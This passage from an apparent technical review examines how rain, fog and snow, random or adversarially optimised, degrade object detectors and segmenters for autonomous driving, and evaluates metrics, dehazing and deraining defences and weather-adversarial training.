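This also affects the matched-rain control. Zhai and colleagues' attack renders 20 versions of the rain for each image, while their random rain appears to be a single draw. If draws were independent and every image had the same 45.5% chance of being misclassified, the worst of 20 random draws would fool Inception v3 almost every time, as often as the optimised rain did. If the same images failed in every draw, the rate would stay at 45.5%. The true rate is somewhere in between, and until it is measured, the 53 points are an upper estimate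 of what the gradients contributed. A fair control on KITTI would also keep the worst of 20 random draws.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, displayed photographs on a screen and filmed each one for five seconds through real raindrops on a pane of glass. They moved and turned the glass at random, without guidance from a network, so the frames come close to repeated random samples. For more than half of the photographs, at least one frame misled the classifier.

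Drops can mislead a classifier at least once in five seconds for half of the photographs even if they rarely mislead it in any single frame. At 25 frames per second, five seconds contain 125 frames. If these were independent and all photographs equally vulnerable, a failure rate of 0.55% per frame would be enough. The actual rate is probably higher, because successive frames show nearly the same drops and the video therefore contains fewer than 125 independent trials. Liu and colleagues note that the result depends on the size and density of the drops.

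Liu and colleagues also generated synthetic drops. When they drew five patterns per image and kept any that worked, they fooled the classifier ResNet50 on 51.2% of images. That would be about 13% per draw if the draws were independent and equally likely to succeed. However, they had trained the generator to mislead a ResNet50, so these drops are not random weather. They report that without this training, only a small number of the generated images misled the target. Much of the optimisation therefore happened during training, before they drew any patterns.

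### Searching over severity and weather settings

Other tests search over a few weather settings and randomise the individual drops. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the mildest weather that changes a detector's output. They used 60 dashcam images and 40 from COCO, and raised the severity of each effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. For each image, they recorded the first severity at which the output differed from the output for the clear image. A weather attack instead fixes a limit on the weather and searches for the most damage within it.

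On average, Faster R-CNN first failed at a severity of 71.9%, compared with 43.5% for YOLOv11s and 43.0% for YOLOv5s. These averages cover seven conditions, four of which are lighting effects such as shadow and sun flare. In the three weather conditions, Faster R-CNN first failed at 70.0% for fog, 62.1% for rain and 36.5% for snow, a mean of 56%.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN can be expected to fail once fog exceeds 70%. This would be far too high as a safety limit, because the fog level at first failure has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points and many images fail well below the average. The percentages are settings in an image-editing library and do not convert to visibility in metres. The test also does not check whether the detector was right on the clear image, so a pedestrian it misses in both the clear and the foggy image does not count as a failure.

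The snow result is the least reliable. All four detectors lost confidence sharply at the first step of 2.5% and then partly recovered as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the way the library draws snow. A search that stops at the first failure would count such a drop as a weakness of the detector, even if the drawing method caused it.

Chance can lower the scores too. If the library scatters new drops or flakes at each step, the search makes up to 40 random draws per image. A detector with a 5% chance of failure at each step, whatever the severity, would first fail, on average, at about 44%. Testing several draws at each severity would show how much of a low score is due to chance rather than severity.

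The simulator study *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* covers more settings but does not optimise any of them. It tests 972 scenarios, which combine three levels each of cloud, precipitation, fog density, sun direction and sun height with four levels of how much of a stop sign is blocked from view. Fog density and sun height affected the five detectors most. The lowest sun position was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the effect of sun height is largely the difference between day and night, which fits Mahin and colleagues' results on real images. The researchers then used these findings to focus a second set of 1,056 scenarios on harsher conditions, doing by hand some of what an optimiser would do.

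The study judged influence partly by how widely the predictions spread. This measure can miss the worst weather, because five detectors that all fail to see the sign agree. In one scenario with an altered sign, their average confidence fell to about 0.15 while the spread narrowed. An optimiser that maximised the spread would avoid such cases. Average confidence at the stopping distance would be a better target. The study puts that distance at 25.55 metres for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour on a dry road, and requires a confidence of 0.75 by then. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the average confidence at that distance was practically zero even in clear weather, so a weather search on this scene could hardly have lowered it further.

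The table compares what each test varies and what it looks for.

| Test | What varies | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Fixed levels of rain and fog | The score at each level |
| *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* | The type of corruption | The lowest score over a whole dataset |
| Liu and colleagues, real drops | The position of drops on glass | Any frame that misleads the classifier |
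| Pettersen and Zhu | Severity | The lowest severity that changes the output |
| *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* | Five weather settings and obstruction | Settings with a wide spread or low confidence |
| Zhai and colleagues | Streak brightness, smoothness and a shared direction | The most damaging rain within fixed limits |

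## Missed pedestrians, small objects and the contrast with classification

A driving system has to detect a pedestrian early enough to brake. At 100 kilometres per hour, that means at least 50 metres away, a figure that *Descriptor* (2026), a paper on a driving dataset, takes from US safety regulations. People that far away are small in the image. In the paper's dataset and a comparable one, more than 35% of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall. A detector can miss many of these people and still have an acceptable average score over all objects and classes.

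### Contrast and size over distance

In the scattering model, fog multiplies the brightness difference between a pedestrian at distance d and the wall directly behind them by exp(−β·d). The pedestrian's height in the image is the focal length times their real height, divided by d. The table uses β = 0.02 per metre, a focal length of 720 pixels, and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide.

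| Distance | Contrast left | Height in pixels | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 67% | 61 | 1,322 |
| 50 m | 37% | 24 | 212 |
| 80 m | 20% | 15 | 83 |

The two losses compound because a detector can make up for weak contrast by combining many pixels, but a distant pedestrian covers few. Averaging n pixels with independent camera noise reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the usable signal is proportional to the contrast times √n. Between 20 and 80 metres, this signal falls by a factor of 4 in clear air and 13 in this fog. The calculation understates how hard the distant pedestrian is to detect, because it assumes that the detector already knows exactly what shape to look for. At 80 metres the head is about two pixels high, and a coat that differs from the wall by 25 of 255 brightness levels in clear air differs by only 5 in the fog.

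The main object in a classification photograph usually avoids both losses because the photographer stood close to it. A dog 0.6 metres tall and 3 metres from the same camera is 144 pixels high and keeps 94% of its contrast. The fog would have to be about 27 times as dense to reduce that to 20%.

As fog thickens, detection can decline faster for medium-sized objects than for the smallest ones. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of synthetic fog to images of drones filmed from the ground. A YOLOv5m detector's mAP was 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air, mainly because it detected fewer drones and with lower confidence. Performance declined fastest on medium-sized drones, 50 to 90 pixels across.

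Two features of this test limit what it shows about pedestrians. The renderer makes fog thickest at the centre of the image and adds no extra fog for a distant drone. The size classes are also too coarse, because "small" covers every object whose box area has a square root below 50 pixels. In the example above, that would include every pedestrian more than about 15 metres away.

### Cars, cyclists and pedestrians on KITTI

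A 2024 robustness benchmark gives separate AP scores for the three KITTI classes. Its snow and fog are random weather, although the benchmark calls them "black-box attacks". Both come from a standard image-corruption library, set to the lowest of its five severity levels.

The table shows AP in per cent in clear weather, snow and fog, in that order.

| Detector | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
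| YOLOv2 | 65.2 / 55.7 / 56.9 | 48.0 / 18.9 / 36.3 | 40.2 / 27.3 / 30.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 80.8 / 63.7 / 63.8 | 44.9 / 19.4 / 29.5 | 55.3 / 27.3 / 42.1 |
| SSD | 82.1 / 73.5 / 58.4 | 46.4 / 20.1 / 14.2 | 42.0 / 33.4 / 20.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.3 / 70.5 / 54.0 | 80.2 / 32.5 / 41.8 | 79.6 / 34.3 / 42.6 |
| FCOS | 90.3 / 70.5 / 71.4 | 87.7 / 47.1 / 63.0 | 78.2 / 50.8 / 59.1 |
| CenterNet | 92.4 / 83.6 / 70.9 | 86.5 / 65.4 / 52.3 | 68.7 / 47.5 / 39.7 |

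All six detectors lost the smallest share of their AP on cars in both kinds of weather. In snow, YOLOv2 lost 14% of its AP for cars, 32% for pedestrians and 61% for cyclists. CenterNet lost 10%, 31% and 24%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The benchmark uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 for every class, whereas KITTI's own threshold for cars is 0.7, so a car box can overlap less with the ground truth here and still count as correct.

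Size probably explains some of the rest, but it can't explain why snow reduced detection performance more for cyclists than for pedestrians on five of the six detectors. A cyclist is about as tall as a pedestrian and much wider from the side. KITTI has fewer training examples of cyclists, and snowflakes easily break up the thin outline of a bicycle. Either could contribute, but the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

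On some detectors, the gap between car and pedestrian losses was narrower in fog than in snow. Faster R-CNN lost 40% of its AP for cars and 47% for pedestrians in fog, compared with 22% and 57% in snow. The library draws fog as a cloudy pattern over the whole image and ignores distance, so a distant pedestrian loses no more contrast than a nearby car. Fog that follows the scattering model would probably widen the gap.

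Results in real weather also suggest that large objects are not always safe. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m lost 52% of its AP for buses in rain and 58% in snow, compared with 24% and 10% for people. The training data contained only 2,732 buses, compared with 16,784 people and 139,549 cars, and those buses were American while the test buses were Swiss. The buses' rarity in the training data and the unfamiliar appearance of the test buses may have mattered more than their size.

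### Misses, wrong labels, misplaced boxes and false alarms

*TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, sorts errors into six types: missed objects, wrong labels, misplaced boxes, boxes that are both mislabeled and misplaced, duplicate boxes, and false alarms.

In mAP, a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist counts as two errors because it lowers recall for pedestrians and adds a false cyclist. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) notes that an object can go undetected because the detector mislabels it, places its box poorly, does both, or misses it completely. It also traces most of the errors that *TIDE* counts as position errors to the part of the detector that assigns classes. Presumably the detector often produces a well-placed box but scores it too low, so only a worse one is kept. When fog seems to push boxes out of place, the cause may therefore be lower confidence in the well-placed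 ones.

Detection errors on foggy driving images can be broken down by type, as *DSD-DA* (2023) did when it used *TIDE* to compare three versions of a detector on Foggy Cityscapes. The main results for optimised weather on KITTI and Cityscapes are mAP scores, which do not show which errors the attack caused.

Other tests suggest that missed objects are more common than false detections, at least for pedestrians. In clear weather, Mahin and colleagues' YOLO11m found 55.2% of the people, and 75.3% of its person boxes were right. At night it found only 36.2%, but 73.9% of its boxes were still right. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites an earlier experiment in which a Faster R-CNN, moved from one driving dataset to another, missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false. That experiment accepted an IoU as low as 0.1, so misplaced boxes can hardly account for the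 misses. It did not separate weather from other differences between the datasets.

False alarms are harder to compare because precision also depends on how many objects there are to find. Mahin and colleagues' Faster R-CNN had a precision for cars of 48% in clear weather and 18% at night, but the clear images contain about 11 cars each and the night images 4. If precision and recall come from the same threshold, the detector produced 9.6 false car detections per clear image and 12.8 per night image, an increase of only a third.

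A single mAP can hide a fall in pedestrian recall. Suppose a street scene has 10 cars, 10 pedestrians and 10 cyclists, and the detector returns no false boxes, so each class's AP equals its recall.

| Weather | Cars found | Pedestrians found | Cyclists found | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |

The detector misses twice as many pedestrians in fog as in rain, but its mAP is the same in both. The AP for pedestrians alone would show the difference here, but it doesn't always. A detector that finds 80% of the pedestrians with a precision of 0.75 throughout has an AP of 0.6, and so does one that finds 60% of them with no false alarms.

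In a real example, YOLO11m's mAP rose slightly in fog, to 68.8, even though its recall for people fell from 55.2% to 45.4%. That drop corresponds to about 23 more misses among the 238 people in the foggy images. The foggy images show different streets, which may explain some of these misses.

### Setting the confidence threshold by weather

If fog lowers a detector's confidence without removing its boxes, a lower threshold can bring the lost pedestrians back, at the price of more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measures that price for a fixed YOLOv8x detector. The researchers calibrate a separate threshold for each weather condition on n labelled images and choose the highest one that satisfies

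(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed per calibration image and α is the share of misses they are willing to accept. The second term acts as if one more image had arrived and the detector had missed everything in it. With 100 calibration images and α = 0.2, R may be at most 19.2%.

On DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, a detector with a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image. On BDD100K, a detector with a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. Bringing misses back within the 20% limit produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, too many for a car to brake for each one and still drive. Tracking boxes over several frames might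 remove many of these false positives, but the study evaluated only single images.

Even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box, so no threshold would keep this detector's misses to, say, 5%.

The 20% limit also applies to all road users combined. If images each have eight vehicles and two pedestrians, a detector that misses 10% of the vehicles and 60% of the pedestrians still meets the limit. A separate limit for pedestrians would need its own calibration, and probably a lower threshold.

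The study then replaces the fixed limit on misses with a setting λ, the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p expected false alarms, and dropping it costs λp. The best rule is therefore to keep the box when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

For λ = 10 the cutoff is 9.1%. The probabilities come from a model fitted on BDD100K and were too low in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes near that cutoff were real, so the rule drops some boxes it should keep. Separate thresholds for each weather condition brought almost no gain, with 0.98 to 1.03 times the combined cost of a single threshold. They hold misses to a chosen limit, but mostly by exchanging one kind of error for the other.

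Weather optimised to fool the detector would undermine the calibration. The limit on misses holds only if the test images come from the same conditions as the calibration images, and an attack changes the images after the threshold is set. The attack could also push a pedestrian's score below 0.001, where lowering the threshold no longer helps.

### Small objects in segmentation

A segmenter can miss a distant pedestrian entirely with almost no effect on its pixel accuracy. A pedestrian of 15 by 6 pixels covers 90 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a 2,048 by 1,024 image, or 0.004%. Labelling all 90 as road would lower a pixel accuracy of 95% to 94.996%. The Cityscapes camera has about three times the focal length of the camera in the fog example, so an adult at 80 metres covers about ten times as many pixels in its images, but still only about 0.04% of the total.

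The standard mIoU is more sensitive because it gives the "person" class the same weight as the road, but people who cover many pixels dominate the score within that class. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) compares two ways of averaging. The usual class-wise mIoU pools the pixels of all images, while the paper's image-wise mIoU computes the IoU in each image and then averages.

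Suppose one photograph shows a bird of 90,000 pixels and another shows a bird of 900. Under attack, a model segments the large bird perfectly but misses the small one entirely. The class-wise IoU for birds, which pools pixels from both photographs, is 90,000/90,900, or 0.99. The image-wise IoU, which averages the scores of 1 and 0 for the two photographs, is 0.5.

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten norm-bounded noise attacks on each image, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, and kept the most damaging result. A segmenter trained on attacked photographs from PASCAL VOC fell from 72.1% to 32.8% in class-wise mIoU, but from 74.1% to 13.2% in image-wise mIoU. In their example images, the attacks removed small birds completely from the segmentation but left more of a large bird. They suggest that the training made the model more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones.

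Their Cityscapes models did not show this gap. One PSPNet segmenter trained only on attacked images scored 20.3% class-wise and 22.7% image-wise under attack. Small objects may be no safer on Cityscapes, though. A street scene usually contains near and far objects of the same class, and the near ones dominate that image's score. If an image has one nearby pedestrian of 20,000 pixels and ten distant ones of 90 pixels each, a model that misses only the distant ones still gets a pedestrian IoU of 0.96. Halmosi and colleagues acknowledge that image-wise averaging works best on photographs with few objects. For street scenes, recall by object height would be more informative, as would Cordts and colleagues' score, which gives small objects more weight.

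An earlier paper, *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023), tested six versions of PSPNet on Cityscapes with noise of at most 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The normally trained version's mIoU fell from 74.6% to 0.36%. The most robust version kept 10.1%, but it started at only 42.5%. The paper doesn't break these results down by object size, though this would hardly matter for the normally trained version, which segmented almost nothing of any size correctly.

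Weather could well have a stronger bias against small objects than this noise does. A rain streak or snowflake a few pixels wide can cover most of a pedestrian who is six pixels wide, but only part of the door of a car close to the camera. Neither evaluation can measure this effect, because norm-bounded noise doesn't cover any part of an object.

### Is detection more fragile than classification?

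Fragility depends partly on what counts as a failure. Suppose weather makes a classifier fail on 10% of photographs and makes a detector lose each object with the same probability of 10%. In a street scene with ten objects, if the losses are independent, the chance that the detector loses at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The detector's failure rate per image is six and a half times the classifier's, although their failure rates per object are the same. The per-image rate may be the right one for a safety test, since one missed pedestrian is enough for a collision, but it doesn't show that detectors recognise objects less well than classifiers.

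Unlike a classifier with one label per image, a detector can also fail partially. It may miss a pedestrian at a crossing but still detect the cars on both sides. The 2024 KITTI benchmark contains an extreme case, though it used an optimised patch in the corner of the image instead of weather. The patch imitated a car, and SSD's AP for cars fell only from 82.1% to 81.0%, while its AP for pedestrians fell from 42.0% to 3.1%. The mAP fell from 56.8% to 41.0%, which alone would suggest a moderate loss across all classes.

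Halmosi and Jelasity argue that segmentation should be as vulnerable as classification, because segmenters usually extract image features with the same networks that classifiers use. The same argument applies to detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Sharing these networks makes a large difference in the features themselves less likely, but the argument has little bearing on objects too small or faint to produce useful features.

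The published scores cannot settle the question because most obvious comparisons between them are invalid. Zhai and colleagues' optimised rain made a classifier fail on 98.6% of photographs and left a detector with an mAP of 5.6%. The failure rate counts wrong labels, one per image, while mAP combines ranking, position and class over many objects and depends on the IoU rule. Subtracting each from its clear-weather value doesn't put them on the same scale. The images also differ, since one set shows large single objects and the other shows whole streets.

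Comparing clear and bad weather within one task can also mislead. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) found that detection scores on ACDC were worse in clear weather than in bad weather. The clear images contain smaller and harder objects, which can outweigh the effect of the weather. Testing on ACDC's clear images therefore avoids a change of country and camera but introduces a new bias, unless researchers also match the objects by size and class.

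Scores from different renderers are not comparable either, even if both effects are called "snow". The KITTI benchmark used a library's mildest setting, while Gao and colleagues' attack on Cityscapes optimised bright flakes over the whole image. A smaller drop in score on the KITTI benchmark is therefore not evidence that its detectors are more robust.

A fair test of detection against classification would use the same objects for both. Researchers could add weather to a street image, run a detector on it, and then crop each labelled object with a small margin for a classifier built on the same feature network. The detector's recall by object height and distance could then be compared directly with the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier also failed on pedestrians 15 pixels tall, their size would explain most of the apparent fragility of detectors. If it recognised them, the detector's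 misses would come from having to find them in the full scene. Optimised weather attacks would have to be run separately against each network, with the same renderer and limits, because rain tuned to the detector would give the classifier an easier test.

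## Removing the weather before the network sees it

A detector or segmenter trained on clear images can stay unchanged if another network, the restorer, first estimates the clear image from the weathered one. Researchers call this task deraining for rain and dehazing for fog. Training a restorer requires no boxes or pixel labels, only pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the weather. In practice, the weather in these pairs is usually synthetic.

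### Deraining trained on optimised rain

Zhai and colleagues also used their rain attack as a defence, which they call defensive deraining. The attack supplies extra training images for a deraining network:

1. Draw k random weights that are positive and add up to 1.
2. Generate k layers of optimised rain for a clear image, each from new random dots.
3. Multiply each layer by its weight and add the layers together.
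4. Add the result to the clear image or to an ordinary rainy version of it, chosen at random.

The network learns to turn these mixed images back into clear ones. Mixing puts streaks of several directions and strengths into one image, but it also weakens the rain as an attack. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, streaks that would each brighten a pixel by 0.3 add only 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06. The procedure also does not optimise the combination.

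The usual measure of restoration quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference from the clear image on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On Rain100H, a standard set of synthetic rainy images, the optimised rain raised the PSNR of the deraining network PReNet from 29.44 to 30.65 decibels. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the typical error fell from 8.6 to 7.5. Slightly more than half of this gain may come from the mixing, because mixed layers of ordinary rain already gave 30.10 decibels.

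Zhai and colleagues then tested whether deraining helps image classifiers. Inception v3 classified 95.9% of the clear images correctly and 54.5% of the rainy ones. Ordinary PReNet raised the second figure to 82.4%, and PReNet trained with optimised rain raised it to 85.6%. The recovery fractions are

ordinary deraining: (82.4 − 54.5)/(95.9 − 54.5) ≈ 67%

deraining trained with optimised rain: (85.6 − 54.5)/(95.9 − 54.5) ≈ 75%

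Three other classifiers gave similar results, with 66 to 72% for ordinary deraining and 73 to 78% for the version trained with optimised rain.

The test used unoptimised rain and four classifiers, so its figures don't measure recovery for a detector, or for any network under optimised rain. It also left out the version of PReNet trained on mixed ordinary rain, so the extra 8 points may come partly from the mixing.

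### Dehazing before a detector

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) placed dehazers in front of a YOLOv8 detector trained on clear images from the CARLA simulator. They tested it on 7,188 frames at each of three fog densities. On clear frames, the detector's mAP was 0.692 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives its mAP in fog, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

| Input to the detector | Light fog (visibility 165 m) | Moderate fog (100 m) | Dense fog (50 m) |
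|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy image | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Dark channel prior | 0.627 (50%) | 0.557 (42%) | 0.438 (40%) |
| DehazeFormer | 0.585 (18%) | 0.501 (18%) | 0.327 (13%) |
| DehazeFormer, fine-tuned on this fog | 0.609 (37%) | 0.559 (43%) | below 0.438 |

The dark channel prior, a 2009 formula that needs no training, assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor image contains something nearly black in at least one colour channel. It attributes any brightness there to fog. After fine-tuning, DehazeFormer, a modern neural network, produced images 10 to 13 decibels closer to the clear originals than the formula's, but the detector did no better on them, except for a negligible lead in moderate fog. The formula's images scored lower than the untreated foggy images on SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the originals.

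Panwar and colleagues explain that PSNR and SSIM give high scores for faithful colour and texture, whereas a detector depends on outlines and contrast. Small objects also barely affect an average over all pixels. For example, suppose a restored image of a million pixels has a PSNR of 30 decibels (an MSE of 0.001). Erasing a pedestrian who covers 100 pixels and differs from the background by 0.3 would add 0.000009 to the MSE and lower the PSNR by 0.04 decibels. A tint that shifts every pixel by 0.1 would lower the PSNR by over 10 decibels but leave the pedestrian clearly visible.

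Another possible cause is that the restorer's output differs from the images the detector was trained on. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reports that, on drone images, the choice of dehazer noticeably affected a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images, but mattered much less once the detector had trained on dehazed images.

Even a perfect dehazer is limited by what the fog leaves in the image. Solving the scattering model for the clear brightness gives

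J = (I − A(1 − t))/t

so the dehazer has to divide by the transmission t. At t = 0.14, this multiplies a distant pedestrian's contrast by about seven, but it also turns camera noise of 2 brightness levels into 14. The pedestrian stands out from the noise no better than before. The same detector trained directly on dense fog reached an mAP of 0.647, so the foggy images still held information that the dehazing pipeline didn't use. All these results come from simulated, unoptimised fog, and the dataset labels only vehicles.

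Dehazing can also do harm in clear weather. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, used a small detector to pick out likely objects, a dehazer to clear mainly those regions, and a large detector to process the result. They trained the dehazer on Foggy Cityscapes. The table compares this method with AOD-Net, an ordinary dehazing network.

| Pipeline | mAP, clear | mAP, fog |
|---|---|---|
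| YOLOv5x alone | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv5x | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Region-guided dehazing, then YOLOv5x | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 0.524 | 0.495 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv8x | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| Region-guided dehazing, then YOLOv8x | 0.515 | 0.611 |

If a car ran the region-guided version with YOLOv5x on every image, more than about 36% of the images would have to be foggy for the gain in fog to outweigh the loss in clear weather. With YOLOv8x, the loss in clear weather was much smaller.

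With YOLOv5x, AOD-Net raised the mAP by 0.097 in fog and by 0.117 on clear images, which had no fog to remove. Some of the gain in fog therefore probably comes from something other than fog removal, such as a general change in contrast. The recovery fraction for this pair is 1.22, which cannot be the share of fog damage repaired because it is greater than 1.

Kumar and Chadha suggest switching the dehazer on only when the fog exceeds a threshold. *ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) also adjusts dehazing to the density of the fog. One network classifies the fog as light, medium or heavy and sends the image to a dehazer with two, four or six processing stages. This takes 30 milliseconds per image on average, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 0.8 metres. On RTTS, a set of about 4,000 real foggy photographs, a YOLOv8 detector reached an mAP of 0.56 with this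 system and 0.51 to 0.55 with five other dehazers.

The comparison has no score for images without dehazing, so it shows which dehazer worked best but not how much dehazing helped. AlHindaassi and colleagues claim gains of up to 13 points, but their largest lead in this comparison is 5 points on average and 10 for a single class. They had also fine-tuned the detector on synthetic fog, so it was no longer trained only on clear weather.

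### Deraining for a segmenter under noise

Jiao, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, trained a derainer to protect a segmenter from rain and norm-bounded noise together. They optimised only the noise, and added the rain as random synthetic streaks to images from Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. In each training round, an attack finds noise that raises the segmenter's loss on the rainy image, and the derainer learns to turn the rainy, noisy image back into the clear one. The segmenter keeps the weights it learned on clear images.

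A variant called AMA (auxiliary mirror attack) trains the derainer to output the clear image plus a faint pattern that lowers the segmenter's loss. The derainer therefore learns to produce images that this segmenter can label more easily, even if they match the clear image slightly less closely.

Jiao and colleagues trained the derainer on noise from one attack, BIM, and tested it on BIM and two others, PGD and CW. The table gives the segmenter PSPNet's mIoU, in per cent, on rainy Cityscapes images with noise of at most 8/255 per pixel.

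| Defence | BIM, 3 steps | BIM, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary derainer | 9.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary derainer and noise-trained segmenter | 38.4 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| PEARL | 47.8 | 41.0 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| PEARL with AMA | 48.6 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 47.7 |

An ordinary derainer was almost useless here because it wasn't trained to remove the noise. PEARL's derainer also worked on PASCAL VOC without retraining. With a segmenter trained on that dataset, it gave an mIoU of about 43% under rain and noise, compared with about 36% for an ordinary derainer with a noise-trained segmenter. The paper's main tables don't include the segmenters' scores on clear images, so a recovery fraction can't be calculated from these results.

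In a separate test with rain alone, PEARL produced better images than the ordinary derainer (33.13 against 31.41 decibels) but a lower mIoU (31.96% against 37.52%). This looks like another case of better images with worse segmentation, but the numbers are hard to trust. PEARL's mIoU was much higher, at 47.8%, with both rain and noise, so the two tests are very unlikely to have used the same set-up.

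### Blurring the input

Blurring is a much simpler way to clean an image. Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tried it on a network that segments the scene, detects objects, finds moving pixels and estimates distances from fisheye cameras. They attacked the network with pixel noise on 100 images, then applied a slight Gaussian blur. The attacks were either untargeted, meant to cause any wrong output, or targeted, meant to cause a particular error. The table shows the percentage of their original scores that segmentation and detection lost when each was the task under attack.

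| Attack | Segmentation | Segmentation, blurred | Detection | Detection, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 34.3 |
| White-box, untargeted | 86.8 | 14.2 | 39.8 | 31.4 |
| White-box, targeted | 32.0 | 5.5 | 71.9 | 30.6 |
| Query-only, untargeted | 26.1 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| Query-only, targeted | 16.1 | 9.2 | 34.4 | 37.9 |

Sobh and colleagues conclude that blurring helps segmentation but not detection. Blurring did reduce the damage from three of the four attacks on detection, but the detector still lost 31 to 38% of its mAP, about as much as it loses from blurring without any attack. An attack on motion detection lowered the object detector's mAP by only 7.1%, but blurring increased that loss to 30.0%. The detector's classes include traffic lights and signs, which are often small, and blurring may remove the detail it needs to find them.

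Against weather, blurring would probably help even less, because smoothing leaves visible streaks and flakes mostly intact.

### Optimising through the restorer

An attacker who has a copy of the restorer G can include it in the optimisation:

maximise L(f(G(R(x, w))), y) subject to w staying within a plausible range

If G is a neural network, an attacker can compute gradients through it as well as through the detector f. Sobh and colleagues blurred the images only after the attack had finished. PEARL's training objective also uses noise computed on the segmenter alone, and its tests appear to have done the same. Both defences were therefore tested against attacks computed without them, and they could score much lower against an attack that takes them into account.

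Restorers are easy to fool. In *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023) attacked six dehazing networks with noise designed to push each network's output as far as possible from its normal output, which requires no clear reference image. On Foggy Cityscapes, noise of at most 2/255 per pixel cut the networks' PSNR from 30.4–35.1 decibels to 14.8–16.0. Random noise four times as strong did less damage to every network, leaving PSNR at 16.8–26.1 decibels.

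The division by t helps explain this. A dehazer has to amplify small brightness differences in thick fog, and it can also amplify an attacker's noise. Consistent with this, noise confined to the foggiest parts of the image did almost as much damage as noise over the whole image.

The attacks on the dehazers also lowered the mIoU of a segmenter run on their output, although the noise did not target it. Another of Gui and colleagues' attacks effectively disables the defence by making the dehazer return the foggy image almost unchanged. *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a similar weakness in deraining networks and considers the effects on human viewers and later vision tasks.

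Training the dehazers on attacked images reduced the damage without eliminating it, and in most cases slightly lowered their performance on ordinary fog.

A weather attack has less freedom than pixel noise, but a derainer gives it new ways to cause errors. The optimiser could search for streaks that the derainer fails to remove, or for rain that makes the derainer erase thin objects, such as poles and bicycle frames, along with the streaks. A recovery fraction for optimised rain on KITTI would therefore need two runs of the attack with the same limits. One would optimise the rain against the detector alone to get the attacked score, and the other against the derainer and detector together to get the defended score.

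## Training detectors and segmenters on optimised weather

A detector or segmenter can be trained on bad weather instead of relying on a restorer to change its input images. The weather can be random, produced by a generative model, or optimised by an attack. In weather-adversarial training, the attack re-optimises the weather against the network as it learns, so each training image shows conditions the network currently handles badly.

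### The training problem and its cost

For a network f with weights θ, a renderer R and a set W of allowed weather parameters, the goal is to

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ max over w in W of L(f_θ(R(x, w)), y) ]

where x is a clear image and y its labels. Training on random weather replaces the inner maximum with an average over random draws from W.

One training step with a K-step attack runs as follows:

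1. Take a batch of clear, labelled images and draw random starting weather for each.
2. Render the weather, run the network forward to get the loss, and run backward through the network and the renderer to get the gradient for w.
3. Move w in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Render the final weather, run forward and backward once more, and update θ while holding w fixed.

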